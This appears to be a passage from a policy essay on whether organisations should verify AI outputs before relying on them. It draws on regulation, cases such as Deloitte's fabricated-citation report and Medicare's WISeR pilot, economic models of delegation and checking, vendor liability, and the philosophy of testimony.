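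The Act also has its own version of the "principal basis" exception. A system in a listed category may be exempt from high-risk status if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work. The developer decides whether a system qualifies and must document that decision.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Act originally set a start date of August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments move it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring many of the systems they already use into compliance.

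| | Checks before reliance | Checks afterwards | Who must produce evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (M-25-21) | System test and impact assessment | Monitoring and appeals | The agency, unless it decides the use isn't high-impact |
| UK guidance | Small pilots, with evaluation before expansion | Published records and questions from audit committees | Managers, when a committee asks |
| Australian policy | Impact assessment for uses in scope | Continued review | The agency's accountable official |
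| EU AI Act | Developer's assessment, then the public body's rights assessment | Monitoring, with human oversight throughout use | The developer first, then the public body |

These rules mostly govern whether an agency may use a system, and leave the agency to decide how closely staff must read the system's outputs. None of them generally requires a person to check each output before it takes effect.

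### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave Australia's employment department a review of the rules and software that the government uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte had charged about A$440,000 for it. After the department published the review, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the review, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the recommendations had not changed.

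Either Deloitte or the department could have looked up the references before anyone relied on the report, but neither did. There were about 140 references, and at the $2 per citation assumed for court filings, checking that they existed would have cost less than $300. Someone would also have had to open the judgment to discover that the quotation was false.

The department trusted the report, and an outsider, Rudge, happened to check it. He recognised the false book partly because he knew the supposed author's work, which few readers would. Testing the department's own AI systems would not have helped, because it was the consultants who had used the tool. An agency that wants to know how a supplier checked its work has to require that information in the contract.

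### A football match that never happened

In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had advised the group that the fans posed a high risk. The force's intelligence included an account of an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that had never taken place.

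The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told Members of Parliament that the force had not used AI and that the mistake came from an internet search. In January 2026 he corrected this, telling them the mistake came from Microsoft Copilot. The police inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the force's case and concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the case. Guildford retired soon afterwards.

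The AI's error was therefore not the only cause of the ban. Officers who already expected trouble had little reason to question a match that supported their view, and correcting the claim might not have changed the decision. But the claim was very easy to check. Anyone could have looked for the match in West Ham's published results or asked which document the claim came from.

Advance testing would probably not have prevented this mistake. The police used a general office assistant, the kind of tool that the US Energy Department had classified as not high-impact, and a test of how well it summarises meetings would reveal little about its knowledge of football. It would have been more useful to require an officer to see a source other than the AI for every factual claim in an intelligence report. That check had to happen before anyone relied on the report, because by the time Guildford corrected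 the record, Aston Villa had played the match without the visiting supporters.

### Disputed denials in Medicare

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, has traditionally let doctors provide most treatments without asking permission. Contractors review claims before or after payment. In January 2026 Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in six states, where patients now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies use AI to help handle the requests. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that officials argue prior approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients describe errors, delays and red tape.

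Medicare's WISeR pilot has more safeguards than its critics sometimes suggest. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that a clinician must review every denial and that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, has responded to criticism by saying that clinicians decide whether to recommend non-payment and that the pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers, according to a summary in The Dispute Index, *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026).

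That reply addresses who makes the decision, but not how often the decision is right or how long it takes. A patient whose request is waiting in a queue can't have the procedure, even though there is no denial for a clinician to review. Hanson reports that between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that the agency questioned.

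The records come from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that wants stronger limits on automated government decisions. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages, which include reports of harm to patients. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) covers another batch. Complaints and warning letters are good evidence that something went wrong, but they can't establish what share of denials were mistaken, or whether the AI, the clinicians or a shortage of staff was responsible. The letters show that CMS was monitoring the companies and found serious problems only after patients had begun to depend on those companies.

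The missing evidence matters more because CMS pays the companies based on requests that don't lead to a paid claim. Suppose a company earns $100 for each denial and loses that fee if a patient successfully appeals. If patients successfully appeal one in ten wrongful denials, the company still keeps an average of $90 for each, so losing the fee is a weak deterrent unless patients appeal much more often. These figures are invented, but any payment of this kind has the same weakness.

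WISeR requires doctors to justify a treatment before it happens. CMS could likewise have checked the companies before the launch by having each one process several hundred past requests. Independent clinicians could have judged the same requests without seeing the companies' decisions, and CMS could have compared the results and measured how long the companies took. It could also have planted unjustified denials to see how many the companies' reviewers stopped. Any testing CMS did was not enough to prevent the early backlogs.

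Congress has left the Medicare prior authorization pilot in place. In July the Senate voted along party lines to reject an attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

### Green's case against human-oversight rules

CMS and OPM both rely on human review to justify their use of AI. Ben Green criticised this kind of justification in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies from around the world. Some of the policies banned decisions made entirely by algorithms, some emphasised that officials could override the algorithm, and some required human oversight to be "meaningful".

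According to Green, the evidence suggests that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, because they often follow bad advice and override good advice. Green also argues that the policies cause harm. They let an agency defend a faulty or inappropriate algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of the officials who chose the tool or the company that built it.

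Green would therefore require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to show that using one for the decision is appropriate at all and to give empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and decide whether to approve it. Under M-25-21, by contrast, the evidence mainly concerns the AI system, and an official inside the agency accepts the risk.

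The first step of the argument is slightly too general, since catch rates depend so much on the kind of error. But this variation supports Green's remedy, because an agency can't assume its own reviewers are good at catching errors. The OPM memo clearly illustrates the second step, since it makes human review a reason to skip other safeguards.

The main objection to the remedy is that agencies must act on imperfect evidence. People wait for benefits while officials run studies, existing processes also produce errors, and some problems appear only in daily use. Agencies may also lack the staff for any oversight. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that budget cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas would instead give AI agents minimal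 privileges and monitor them continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of human oversight at the same event.

Rojas is at least open about the shortage of reviewers, which is better than promising a review nobody has time to do. His alternative of limiting access suits computer security, where it restricts the damage an agent can do. It would not help a claimant whose letter has the wrong amount, because the system is allowed to write that letter.

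The objection is persuasive against requiring certainty, but Green's remedy doesn't have to require it. How much evidence an agency needs depends on how the AI compares with the current process, a comparison OMB already asks for in its impact assessments. Suppose caseworkers at the benefits office get 3% of letters wrong when writing unaided. If 2% of AI drafts are wrong, the new system produces fewer errors even if reviewers catch none, so the office can reasonably start before measuring how many errors reviewers catch. If 4% of the drafts are wrong, the office is relying on its reviewers, who must catch at least a quarter of the errors just to match the old process.

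A small test could show whether reviewers catch more than 25% of errors, which is a low threshold. If the office planted 20 realistic errors and reviewers stopped 12, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 36% to 81%. That range is wide, but all of it is above 25%, so the reviewers would have cleared the threshold for errors of that kind. An agency without time to run this test probably also lacks the time to review thousands of letters properly.

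## Why organisations deploy before they verify

A benefits office with no time to review its AI-drafted letters could decide not to send them, but organisations in that position often go ahead anyway. They can do so without being careless or overconfident, because workers, managers and vendors can each gain from unchecked outputs while other people bear most of the harm from errors.

### The worker's choice

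*Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI system, with or without checking the result. The worker knows how reliable the AI is and chooses the option that suits them best, so automation bias plays no part. Both the worker and the institution want the task to succeed, but the institution has more at stake and cares less about the worker's effort.

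In the paper's example, a success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, and they lose 6 and 12 respectively from a failure. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The labour of doing the task by hand reduces the worker's payoff by 5 × (1 − efficiency), and the institution counts only 30% of that reduction. The AI's labour reduces neither payoff. For a worker with an efficiency of 0.3, the reduction is 3.5 per task done by hand.

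| | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 3.5 = 1.0 | 0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 3.5 = 6.45 |
| AI, unchecked | 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 | 0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9 |

If this worker can't detect the AI's errors, they will still give it the task, because they save 3.5 in effort and lose only 1.4 from the extra failures. The institution's utility falls from 6.45 to 4.9, below the paper's minimum standard of 6.4, even though the worker has reasoned correctly and has no false beliefs about the AI.

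The result is much better when the worker is good at finding errors. In the model, the worker catches a share of errors equal to 1 − 1/(1 + 2as), where a is their detection ability and s is their checking effort, from 0 to 1. Full effort reduces the worker's utility by 1, and they redo a task by hand if they find an error in it. With a detection ability of 1, the highest in the paper's example, the worker chooses an effort of about 0.61 and catches 55% of errors, and the institution's utility rises to 8.3. Extending the formula to an ability of 5 gives a catch rate of 80% and a utility of about 9.9. The worker is also better off than if they did the task by hand or delegated it without checking.

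Workers who are less able to detect errors may not check at all, even when the institution would benefit. Suppose a worker's detection ability is 0.2. At full effort they would catch 29% of errors and raise the institution's utility from 4.9 to just over 6.4, enough to meet the standard. But their own utility would fall from 3.1 to 2.8, so they don't check. If the institution could observe effort and paid for it in proportion, up to 0.5, the worker would check at full effort and the institution would still have 5.9 after paying. In practice, though, effort is hard to observe. A log can record that a caseworker opened the claimant's file, but not that they read it.

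Some employers reward the use of AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work.

In the model, a target like this can harm the institution when workers are quick but poor at spotting AI errors. A worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and no ability to detect errors gets 3.5 from doing the task by hand and 3.1 from delegating it, so they do it by hand, and the institution gets 7.2. With a bonus of 0.5 for using AI, the worker delegates instead, and the institution gets 4.4 after the cost of the bonus. Usage targets make more sense where staff avoid a tool that would help them, as the paper-mill operators did, but an employer could count only the outputs that have been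 checked.

A better AI system can have the same effect as the bonus. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the same worker switches to delegating, which gives them 3.8, while the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to 6.2. At 80%, the institution would get 8.8 without any checking. In this example, an AI that is almost as good as the worker is more dangerous than one that is clearly worse, because the worker has no reason to use the worse one.

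The numbers in the paper were chosen to make these effects visible, so they can't show how common the problem is. The prediction that some workers won't check at all also depends on the first bit of checking taking as much effort as any other. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) assumes instead that the first bit takes almost no effort. In that model, an owner whose AI diverts resources would always want some verification, though perhaps too little. The assumption of equal effort seems more realistic for a benefits letter, because a caseworker has to open the file and find the right page before they can discover anything.

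*Delegation and Verification Under AI* also applies its model to real data from one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 cases with the AI, while the AI alone did so in 14 cases. Using the AI cut the clinician's average time per case from 173 to 117 seconds. This fits the model's trade-off, though a difference of two cases could easily be chance. The paper offers the exercise only as an illustration, and by its calculation this clinician would have preferred to work without the AI.

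### The organisation's choice

An employer could insist on checks, but it may also gain by leaving them out. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain this by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. In the simplest version of their model:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ scale of computing

cost to verify = wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ reviewer's experience

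A firm automates a task if automating it costs less than the human wage, and it can afford to verify the result if checking costs less than its verification budget. Growth in computing lowers the cost of automating tasks but not the cost of checking the results. Firms therefore face a growing set of tasks that AI can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

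Suppose the benefits office pays $30 for each AI draft and $15 for a caseworker to check it. Dropping the check would save a third of the cost. If the price of a draft falls to 10 cents, dropping the check would save 99% of the cost. The check is worth as much as before, but a manager under pressure to cut spending has little else to cut.

The office's decision also depends on how much of the harm it pays for. At an error rate of 2%, with the earlier figures, a check prevents an average of $24 of harm per letter. It costs the office $15 and costs claimants $2 in delay. Checking therefore saves $7 a letter overall, but it saves the office money only if the office bears more than 15/24, or 62.5%, of the harm, so an office that bore half would send the letters unchecked.

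Verification can also benefit competitors. If one hospital pays for a careful test of a diagnostic tool and publishes the results, every other hospital can use them. Each hospital then has a reason to wait for another to pay, and the test may never happen.

The model derives some of its conclusions and builds others into its assumptions:

| Assumption | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| Computing keeps growing | Nearly every task eventually becomes cheap to automate |
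| Reviewers' experience fades without practice, and automation reduces practice | Verification becomes more expensive unless people get practice in some other way |
| A firm bears only part of the harm from its errors | It spends too little on verification |
| AI reviewers share the blind spots of the systems they review | Automated review can make a firm look safer than it is |

Catalini and colleagues only sketch the argument for the third row and leave its full treatment to a later version of the paper. The second row has some indirect support from research they cite, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. But a fall in junior employment doesn't show that the remaining staff are worse at finding errors. If caseworkers got half as much practice, their long-run experience in the model would also halve. This would raise the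 cost of a check from $15 to $30, and the office's break-even error rate for checking before posting from about 1.4% to 2.7%.

Human verification is scarce in this model partly by definition. Once software can perform a check, such as running a test on code, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution rather than human verification. An office that automated the comparison of letters with tax records would need fewer reviewers, even if human verification in their sense remained just as expensive. The formula also exaggerates the cost of some checks. A caseworker with the payslip can find a mistake in a claimant's income immediately, even though the mistake may not cause an appeal for months.

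In the model, a firm's best verification budget rises with its liability for errors and the number of AI agents it uses, and falls as the agents become more reliable. Deploying without verification is the profitable choice mainly when liability is low.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) starts from a similar gap between the costs of producing and verifying work but predicts more caution. It argues that AI agents make it cheaper for firms to assemble work from many outside suppliers, but not to defend the results, so expensive verification should make firms less willing to reorganise around such agents. The two predictions are compatible if firms differ in how much they have to answer for their work. An auditor who must sign the accounts may refuse a tool whose results it can't defend, while a company sending out marketing emails may use the same tool unchecked. The paper presents its argument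 as a theory to test, and adds that the effect should weaken if better evaluation tools become available.

### Time saved, and time lost to rework

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI saves many workers time, but that they or their colleagues lose part of it to corrections. Workday (2026), which sells HR and finance software, reported that nearly 40% of the time saved went on rework. According to Channel Insider's *Why AI Productivity Gains Disappear into Rework*, the survey had 3,200 respondents, including full-time employees who actively use AI at organisations with more than $100 million in annual revenue. About 85% of employees said they saved one to seven hours a week.

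The full report, Workday's *Beyond Productivity*, puts the loss at roughly 37% of the time saved and says that only 14% of employees consistently achieve net-positive outcomes. The 14% figure makes AI sound worse than the 37% figure does. A worker who saves five hours and loses 37% of them still gains more than three hours, so the average result is a gain even if few people benefit consistently. Workday also has a commercial interest in the result, because it blames "generic tools" in its press release and sells specialised ones.

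Some rework falls on people who never chose to use AI. Fortune (2025) describes a survey of 1,150 US employees about "workslop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work that others have to deal with. Forty per cent had received some in the past month, and each instance took them almost two hours to handle. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for an affected employee, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

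That estimate probably overstates the cost of AI by a lot. AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* quotes one of the researchers saying that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than the employee would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. On that basis, AI accounts for about a sixth of the cost, or $1.5 million. Even that figure doesn't subtract any time the sender saved, and it relies on employees' guesses about how long the work would have taken them if the sender hadn't used AI.

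Another vendor, the automation company Zapier, surveyed more than 1,100 US workers who use AI. ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* reports that respondents spent an average of four and a half hours a week correcting or redoing AI outputs, yet 92% said AI made them more productive. About a quarter reported customer complaints caused by poor outputs, and 28% said someone had rejected their work. The 92% could be right if AI saves them more time than they spend on corrections, but they may also notice fast drafts more readily than slow corrections.

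The largest recent survey, a university study called *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), covered 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9% reported saving eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. An average for a whole organisation can therefore hide a few people with large gains and many with almost none.

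None of these surveys shows that errors are erasing the gains from AI, although Wilkins (2026) claims this in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*. The article is more useful for its account of work by Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, on why checking is hard to plan. People who write a letter usually know when they have finished, but people who check one have no obvious point at which to stop because they don't know whether it contains an error. If an office lets each caseworker decide when to stop, they will probably stop when the next deadline arrives. A fixed list of facts to compare with the file would give them a better stopping point.

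Managers may overestimate the benefits of AI even if every worker reports their own time honestly. Suppose an analyst uses AI to finish a report 30 minutes sooner, but three colleagues each spend an extra 20 minutes dealing with its flaws. The organisation has lost a net 30 minutes, but the analyst's manager sees only that the report was finished sooner. Correcting the estimate would require measuring the time until the work is usable, including corrections by other people.

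### What vendors sell and what they promise

Most AI vendors charge for access or use, whether or not the outputs are right. Microsoft launched its 365 Copilot assistant for businesses in 2023 at $30 per user per month. Developers who connect their own software to a model usually pay for the amount of text the model processes. If a benefits office needs three attempts to get a usable letter, it pays for all three. Vendors still have reasons to improve accuracy, because dissatisfied customers can leave, but they earn nothing directly when a customer checks the outputs.

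Payment by result gives the vendor a stronger incentive, provided someone verifies the result. Intercom, a customer-service software company, introduced a chatbot that costs 99 cents for each conversation it resolves. Intercom's definition of a resolution included conversations in which the customer left without asking for more help. Some of those customers had their answer, but others may have given up or believed a wrong answer.

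Vendors' terms often leave checking to the customer. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 required users to evaluate outputs for accuracy before using or sharing them. They also capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, a customer paying $30 a month could recover at most $360, less than a fifth of the $2,000 of harm caused by one wrong letter in the benefits example.

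Some of this division of labour is reasonable. The vendor has never seen the claimant's payslip, so only the office can check the income figure. But the vendor has tested its system on far more cases than any one customer and is much better placed to say how often it fails at particular tasks. Customers need that information to decide how much to check, and terms that assign them all the checking don't provide it.

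The work of checking also falls unevenly on users. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, where models often have less information about local institutions and languages. Among people who reported unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. The survey can't establish that bad answers caused the extra checking, since careful people may notice more errors. It does suggest that customers whom a system serves poorly may have to do extra checking that its price doesn't reflect, which is especially burdensome where mobile data is expensive.

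Regulators have challenged some accuracy claims. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. To establish a rate that low, the company would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors, checked by reviewers who would have caught any. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably misleading. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about how it measured accuracy. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when it was 53% accurate in tests on general writing.

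A vendor can also mislead a customer without making any false claim, because a demonstration is a very weak test. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services, each with three set-ups. Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed a demonstration standard, which required one fully correct run on one case. Only 32 met a production standard, which required at least 99% accuracy over repeated runs, identical answers to identical inputs, quotations that appeared in the source, and confidence ratings that helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

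The exact numbers depend on thresholds that Ahuja chose from professional experience, and most of the documents were synthetic. But one result shows how a demonstration could mislead a buyer. One model got 93% of all its answers right but only 32% when it had to reconcile accounts. On the simpler question of whether an account balanced at all, it did about as well as guessing, so it had roughly an even chance of passing a single demonstration of that question. A buyer who saw it pass would have learned almost nothing about whether it could find the missing amount.

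Careful vendors may struggle to compete in such a market. If two products look equally good in a demonstration, the vendor that spent more on testing has to charge more or earn less. Catalini and colleagues compare this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay extra for one. Published results from independent tests would help careful vendors as well as buyers.

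### Liability, insurance and reputation

The models that explain unchecked use also predict that it will become less attractive as organisations pay for more of the harm it causes. Courts have made some organisations pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 in damages, interest and fees because its website chatbot had given him wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him.

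A payment that small is a weak incentive unless many customers make a claim. If only one in ten people who received a wrong benefits letter got full compensation, the office would bear about 10% of the harm, below the 62.5% at which checking starts to save it money. Liability works better when victims can easily discover the error and the damages are large, as with a serious medical injury. Liability can also make organisations too cautious. A hospital that fears lawsuits over AI errors might reject a tool that makes fewer mistakes than its staff, or add reviews that create a paper trail but catch few errors.

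Insurance can strengthen the effect of liability or cancel it. Suppose the benefits office were liable for all the harm from its letters. At an error rate of 2%, claims would come to $400,000 a year without checks and $160,000 with them. An insurer that could see the checks and measure their catch rate could lower the premium by $240,000, which would more than cover the $150,000 cost of reviewers. If the premium were the same either way, the office would save money by dropping the reviewers.

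Some insurers have chosen not to cover harm from generative AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude such harm from general liability policies. An organisation with this exclusion has to pay claims itself, so it has more reason to check AI outputs. But a small company may be unable to pay, leaving the victim uncompensated. Cover that depends on evidence of testing would protect victims better, though insurers need a record of past losses to price it.

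Damage to its reputation can cost an organisation more than any claim against it, as Deloitte found when its report for the Australian government turned out to contain invented references. The risk of such damage is a strong incentive to prevent errors that outsiders can recognise and journalists can explain, but a much weaker incentive to prevent omissions. If a letter from a benefits office fails to mention a disability supplement, the claimant may never know, and the office's reputation doesn't suffer. An organisation that worries mainly about embarrassment will therefore tend to check citations and neglect errors that are harder to detect.

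### Vendors that sell easier checking

Vendors can also make money by making their outputs easier to verify. In Ahuja's tests, a customer using a plain set-up had to review every answer because nothing showed which ones were doubtful. When the system had to cite its sources and state its confidence in each answer, the customer could start with the answers given the lowest confidence. Reviewing 49% of answers was then enough to keep the remaining errors within 1% of answers in 17 of 20 cases. Overall accuracy was no higher than with the plain set-up, so the benefit came from knowing which answers to review.

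Having the AI check its own work as well reduced the share to 44%, but the system took 2.3 times as long as the plain one and stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20 cases. The difference between 16 and 17 is too small to matter, so the extra check seems to have made the review slightly lighter but the system slower.

If the benefits office could review 49% of its letters instead of all of them, it would save about $76,500 a year at $15 a check, and a vendor could charge for that. The office would need a stricter error limit than Ahuja's, though, because each letter contains several answers. If the decision, weekly amount, rule and deadline each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, almost 4% of letters will contain a mistake. The office would also have to test the confidence ratings on its own letters, because when Ahuja's systems summarised real financial filings,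 their ratings were hardly better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones.

Catalini and colleagues expect some vendors to go further and insure their results, compensating the customer when one is wrong. The vendor would then gain from every error it prevents. This seems most practical where both sides can agree on what went wrong, as with a miscalculated payment. It would be much harder to insure a legal argument, which might lose in court even if it was sound.

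### What wide use can reveal

The best argument for deploying early is that some evidence comes only from wide use. A small pilot can't detect rare errors and may include few of the people and situations that cause trouble. Catalini and colleagues argue that when anyone can download an AI model, organisations use it under different conditions and together can discover failures that one developer's tests would miss.

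Deploying widely before verifying can produce the evidence sooner. To show that a drafting system makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 letters, an office would need about 30,000 letters without a serious error. The benefits office would take three years to send that many. Fifty offices of the same size would take about three weeks, and they could finish before the vendor changed the model. If the system makes fewer errors than caseworkers do, waiting also harms claimants, who keep getting the worse letters in the meantime.

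But sending letters produces evidence only if someone checks them or tracks what happens to the people who receive them. Hundreds of hospitals had installed Epic's sepsis model before the University of Michigan published its test, but their use of the model had not shown the public how many cases it missed. Companies may also keep what they learn to themselves, particularly when it is embarrassing.

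The fifty offices could check all 30,000 letters for errors that a reviewer can find in the text, before posting them, and share the results. At $15 a letter, this would cost $450,000, or $9,000 per office. Wide use makes the test faster and cheaper for each office, but it doesn't give them a reason to skip the check.

Other problems become visible only after people act on the outputs. Claimants may misunderstand a letter that every reviewer considers accurate, and a patient may react badly to a drug that was a reasonable choice. Checking beforehand would not reveal how often this happens. To find out, the offices would have to record appeals and complaints in the same way as offices still writing letters by hand, then compare the two groups. They could choose at random which offices start first, so that a difference in appeals is unlikely to reflect a difference in the claimants.

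## The argument for requiring verification first

The benefits office might save money by posting its letters unchecked and still have a duty to check them. The argument for such a duty has five premises:

1. A fluent output gives its user little sign of whether it is wrong.
2. The people harmed by an error did not accept the risk and can't check the output themselves.
3. One system's error can repeat across thousands of cases before anyone notices.
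4. An organisation can answer for a decision only if it had grounds for it.
5. A sufficient check is available at a bearable cost.

The conclusion is that the organisation should verify before relying on AI. It also depends on an unstated principle, that nobody should put other people at risk without grounds if getting those grounds would not be too burdensome. Few people would reject this principle. The ambiguity of "verify" is a bigger problem, because the word can mean checking every output or testing the system, and most of the premises support one of these much better than the other.

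### Confident errors

AI systems can express as much confidence in a wrong answer as in a right one. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law. The models did well on established principles of contract law but had trouble with recent changes to statutes, and their rate of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7%. Liu and colleagues cite research in which older models gave ranges that should have contained the right answer 99% of the time but did so only 65% of the time on average.

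A run of correct text can also make a reader less careful. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a very simplified model of how AI generates text, applied to the brief in *Mata v. Avianca*. The model represents each kind of content, such as a correct legal argument or an invented case, as a short list of numbers, and at each step it produces the kind that best matches the text so far. It restates the facts twice, produces six pieces of correct legal analysis, and then invents a case, so a lawyer who checked only the opening would have found nothing wrong.

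This is a good warning about spot checks but weak evidence about real systems. With the numbers Restrepo and colleagues chose, an invented case matches correct analysis better than further correct analysis does, so any long enough run of correct text would end in a fabrication.

The main objection to the first premise is that many errors do show. Workers checking emissions figures caught most simple slips, and some systems give confidence ratings that help to identify doubtful answers. The premise therefore holds only for some errors and some readers, most clearly when a reader has nothing to compare the output with. It supports checking the output against its source, such as a payslip, rather than relying on a careful read.

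People may also learn to check only after a bad experience. In a survey of 380 law students, part of the study of Indian law, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often, though this is only a correlation between self-reports. If people do learn this way, a caseworker may have little chance to learn, because the claimant suffers the error and the caseworker may never hear about it.

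### Why people believe what others tell them

People believe most of what others tell them without checking, so a defender of AI could ask why its outputs should be treated differently. Philosophers call what people tell each other testimony, and have long disagreed about whether a hearer needs evidence that the speaker is reliable.

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* that people trust reports only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. Experience has also taught them that reports are usually accurate because most people have fairly good memories, tend to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught in a lie. Hume considered a report suspect when, for example, witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in what they claim, or speak too hesitantly or too insistently.

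Thomas Reid, another Scottish philosopher, thought that belief comes first. Diller (2010), in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*, quotes the 1764 passage in which Reid describes two natural principles that "tally with each other". One is a tendency to speak the truth, so strong that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for each lie. The other is a tendency to believe what others say, which is unlimited in children until they encounter deceit and stays fairly strong throughout life.

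Philosophers still defend versions of both views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Hume's successors require positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, while Reid's allow people to believe a speaker unless they have a reason not to. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer despite knowing nothing about the stranger, which supports Reid's side. In an example that supports Hume's side, aliens drop a notebook that seems to say, in English, that tigers have eaten their friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt the notebook but would be foolish to believe it.

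Like the notebook, an AI system doing an unfamiliar task writes in a familiar language, but the reader doesn't know what usually makes it write something true. Reid's default makes sense for people because hearers' tendency to believe fits speakers' tendency to be truthful. AI developers train their systems to be accurate, with some success, but nothing guarantees that the systems' accuracy will match readers' tendency to believe them. Liu and colleagues also describe models that agree with users who are wrong. A vendor can lose its reputation, but the drafting system itself has no sense of shame to keep it honest, as a person might.

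The part of Reid's account about hearers still seems to apply. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. Only about 17% reported checking the advice independently, for example by consulting a professional or comparing several models. In 30 of the discussions, the person showed the advice to other Reddit users early enough for their comments to affect what happened next. Some people may have checked without mentioning it, but Owens and colleagues conclude that many acted on the advice because it read like a lawyer's and felt reassuring.

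The disagreement between Hume and Reid matters less for AI than for people. Even in Reid's view, a hearer loses the right to believe a source by default once they have a good reason to doubt it. Anyone who knows that leading models invent facts has such a reason, at least for tasks nobody has tested them on. Both sides should therefore want positive evidence before an organisation relies on an AI system.

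Hume's account also implies that a good record on the task could be that evidence, even if the system has no conscience. People believe a thermometer without supposing that it is honest, because someone has checked thermometers of that type against known temperatures. The equivalent for AI is testing the system, so the philosophy of testimony gives little support to checking every output of a system that has done well in testing.

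### The harm done by waiting

Benefit claimants clearly fit the second premise. Nolla's acne patients fit it less well because they chose an AI prescription, although they can't check it. The office could also let claimants choose between an AI-drafted letter today and a caseworker's letter in three weeks. But the choice would mean little unless the office could tell them how often each kind of letter is wrong, so it would still need a test even if it asked for consent.

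The strongest objection is that people whom the AI would have helped didn't accept the risk of waiting either. United Nations University gives the example of an agricultural sensor that is less accurate than a laboratory but can transform farming where the alternative is no measurement. A tenant who can't get a lawyer might likewise be better off with an AI system that makes some mistakes than with no help.

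How much an organisation loses by waiting depends on how likely the system is to perform badly. Suppose caseworkers get 3% of letters wrong, and testing the AI would take three months, during which the office sends 2,500 letters. The AI probably gets 2% wrong, but it may get 10% wrong.

| Chance that the AI is the bad one | Expected wrong letters if the office uses it during the test | Expected wrong letters if the office waits |
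|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 75 |
| 12.5% | 75 | 75 |
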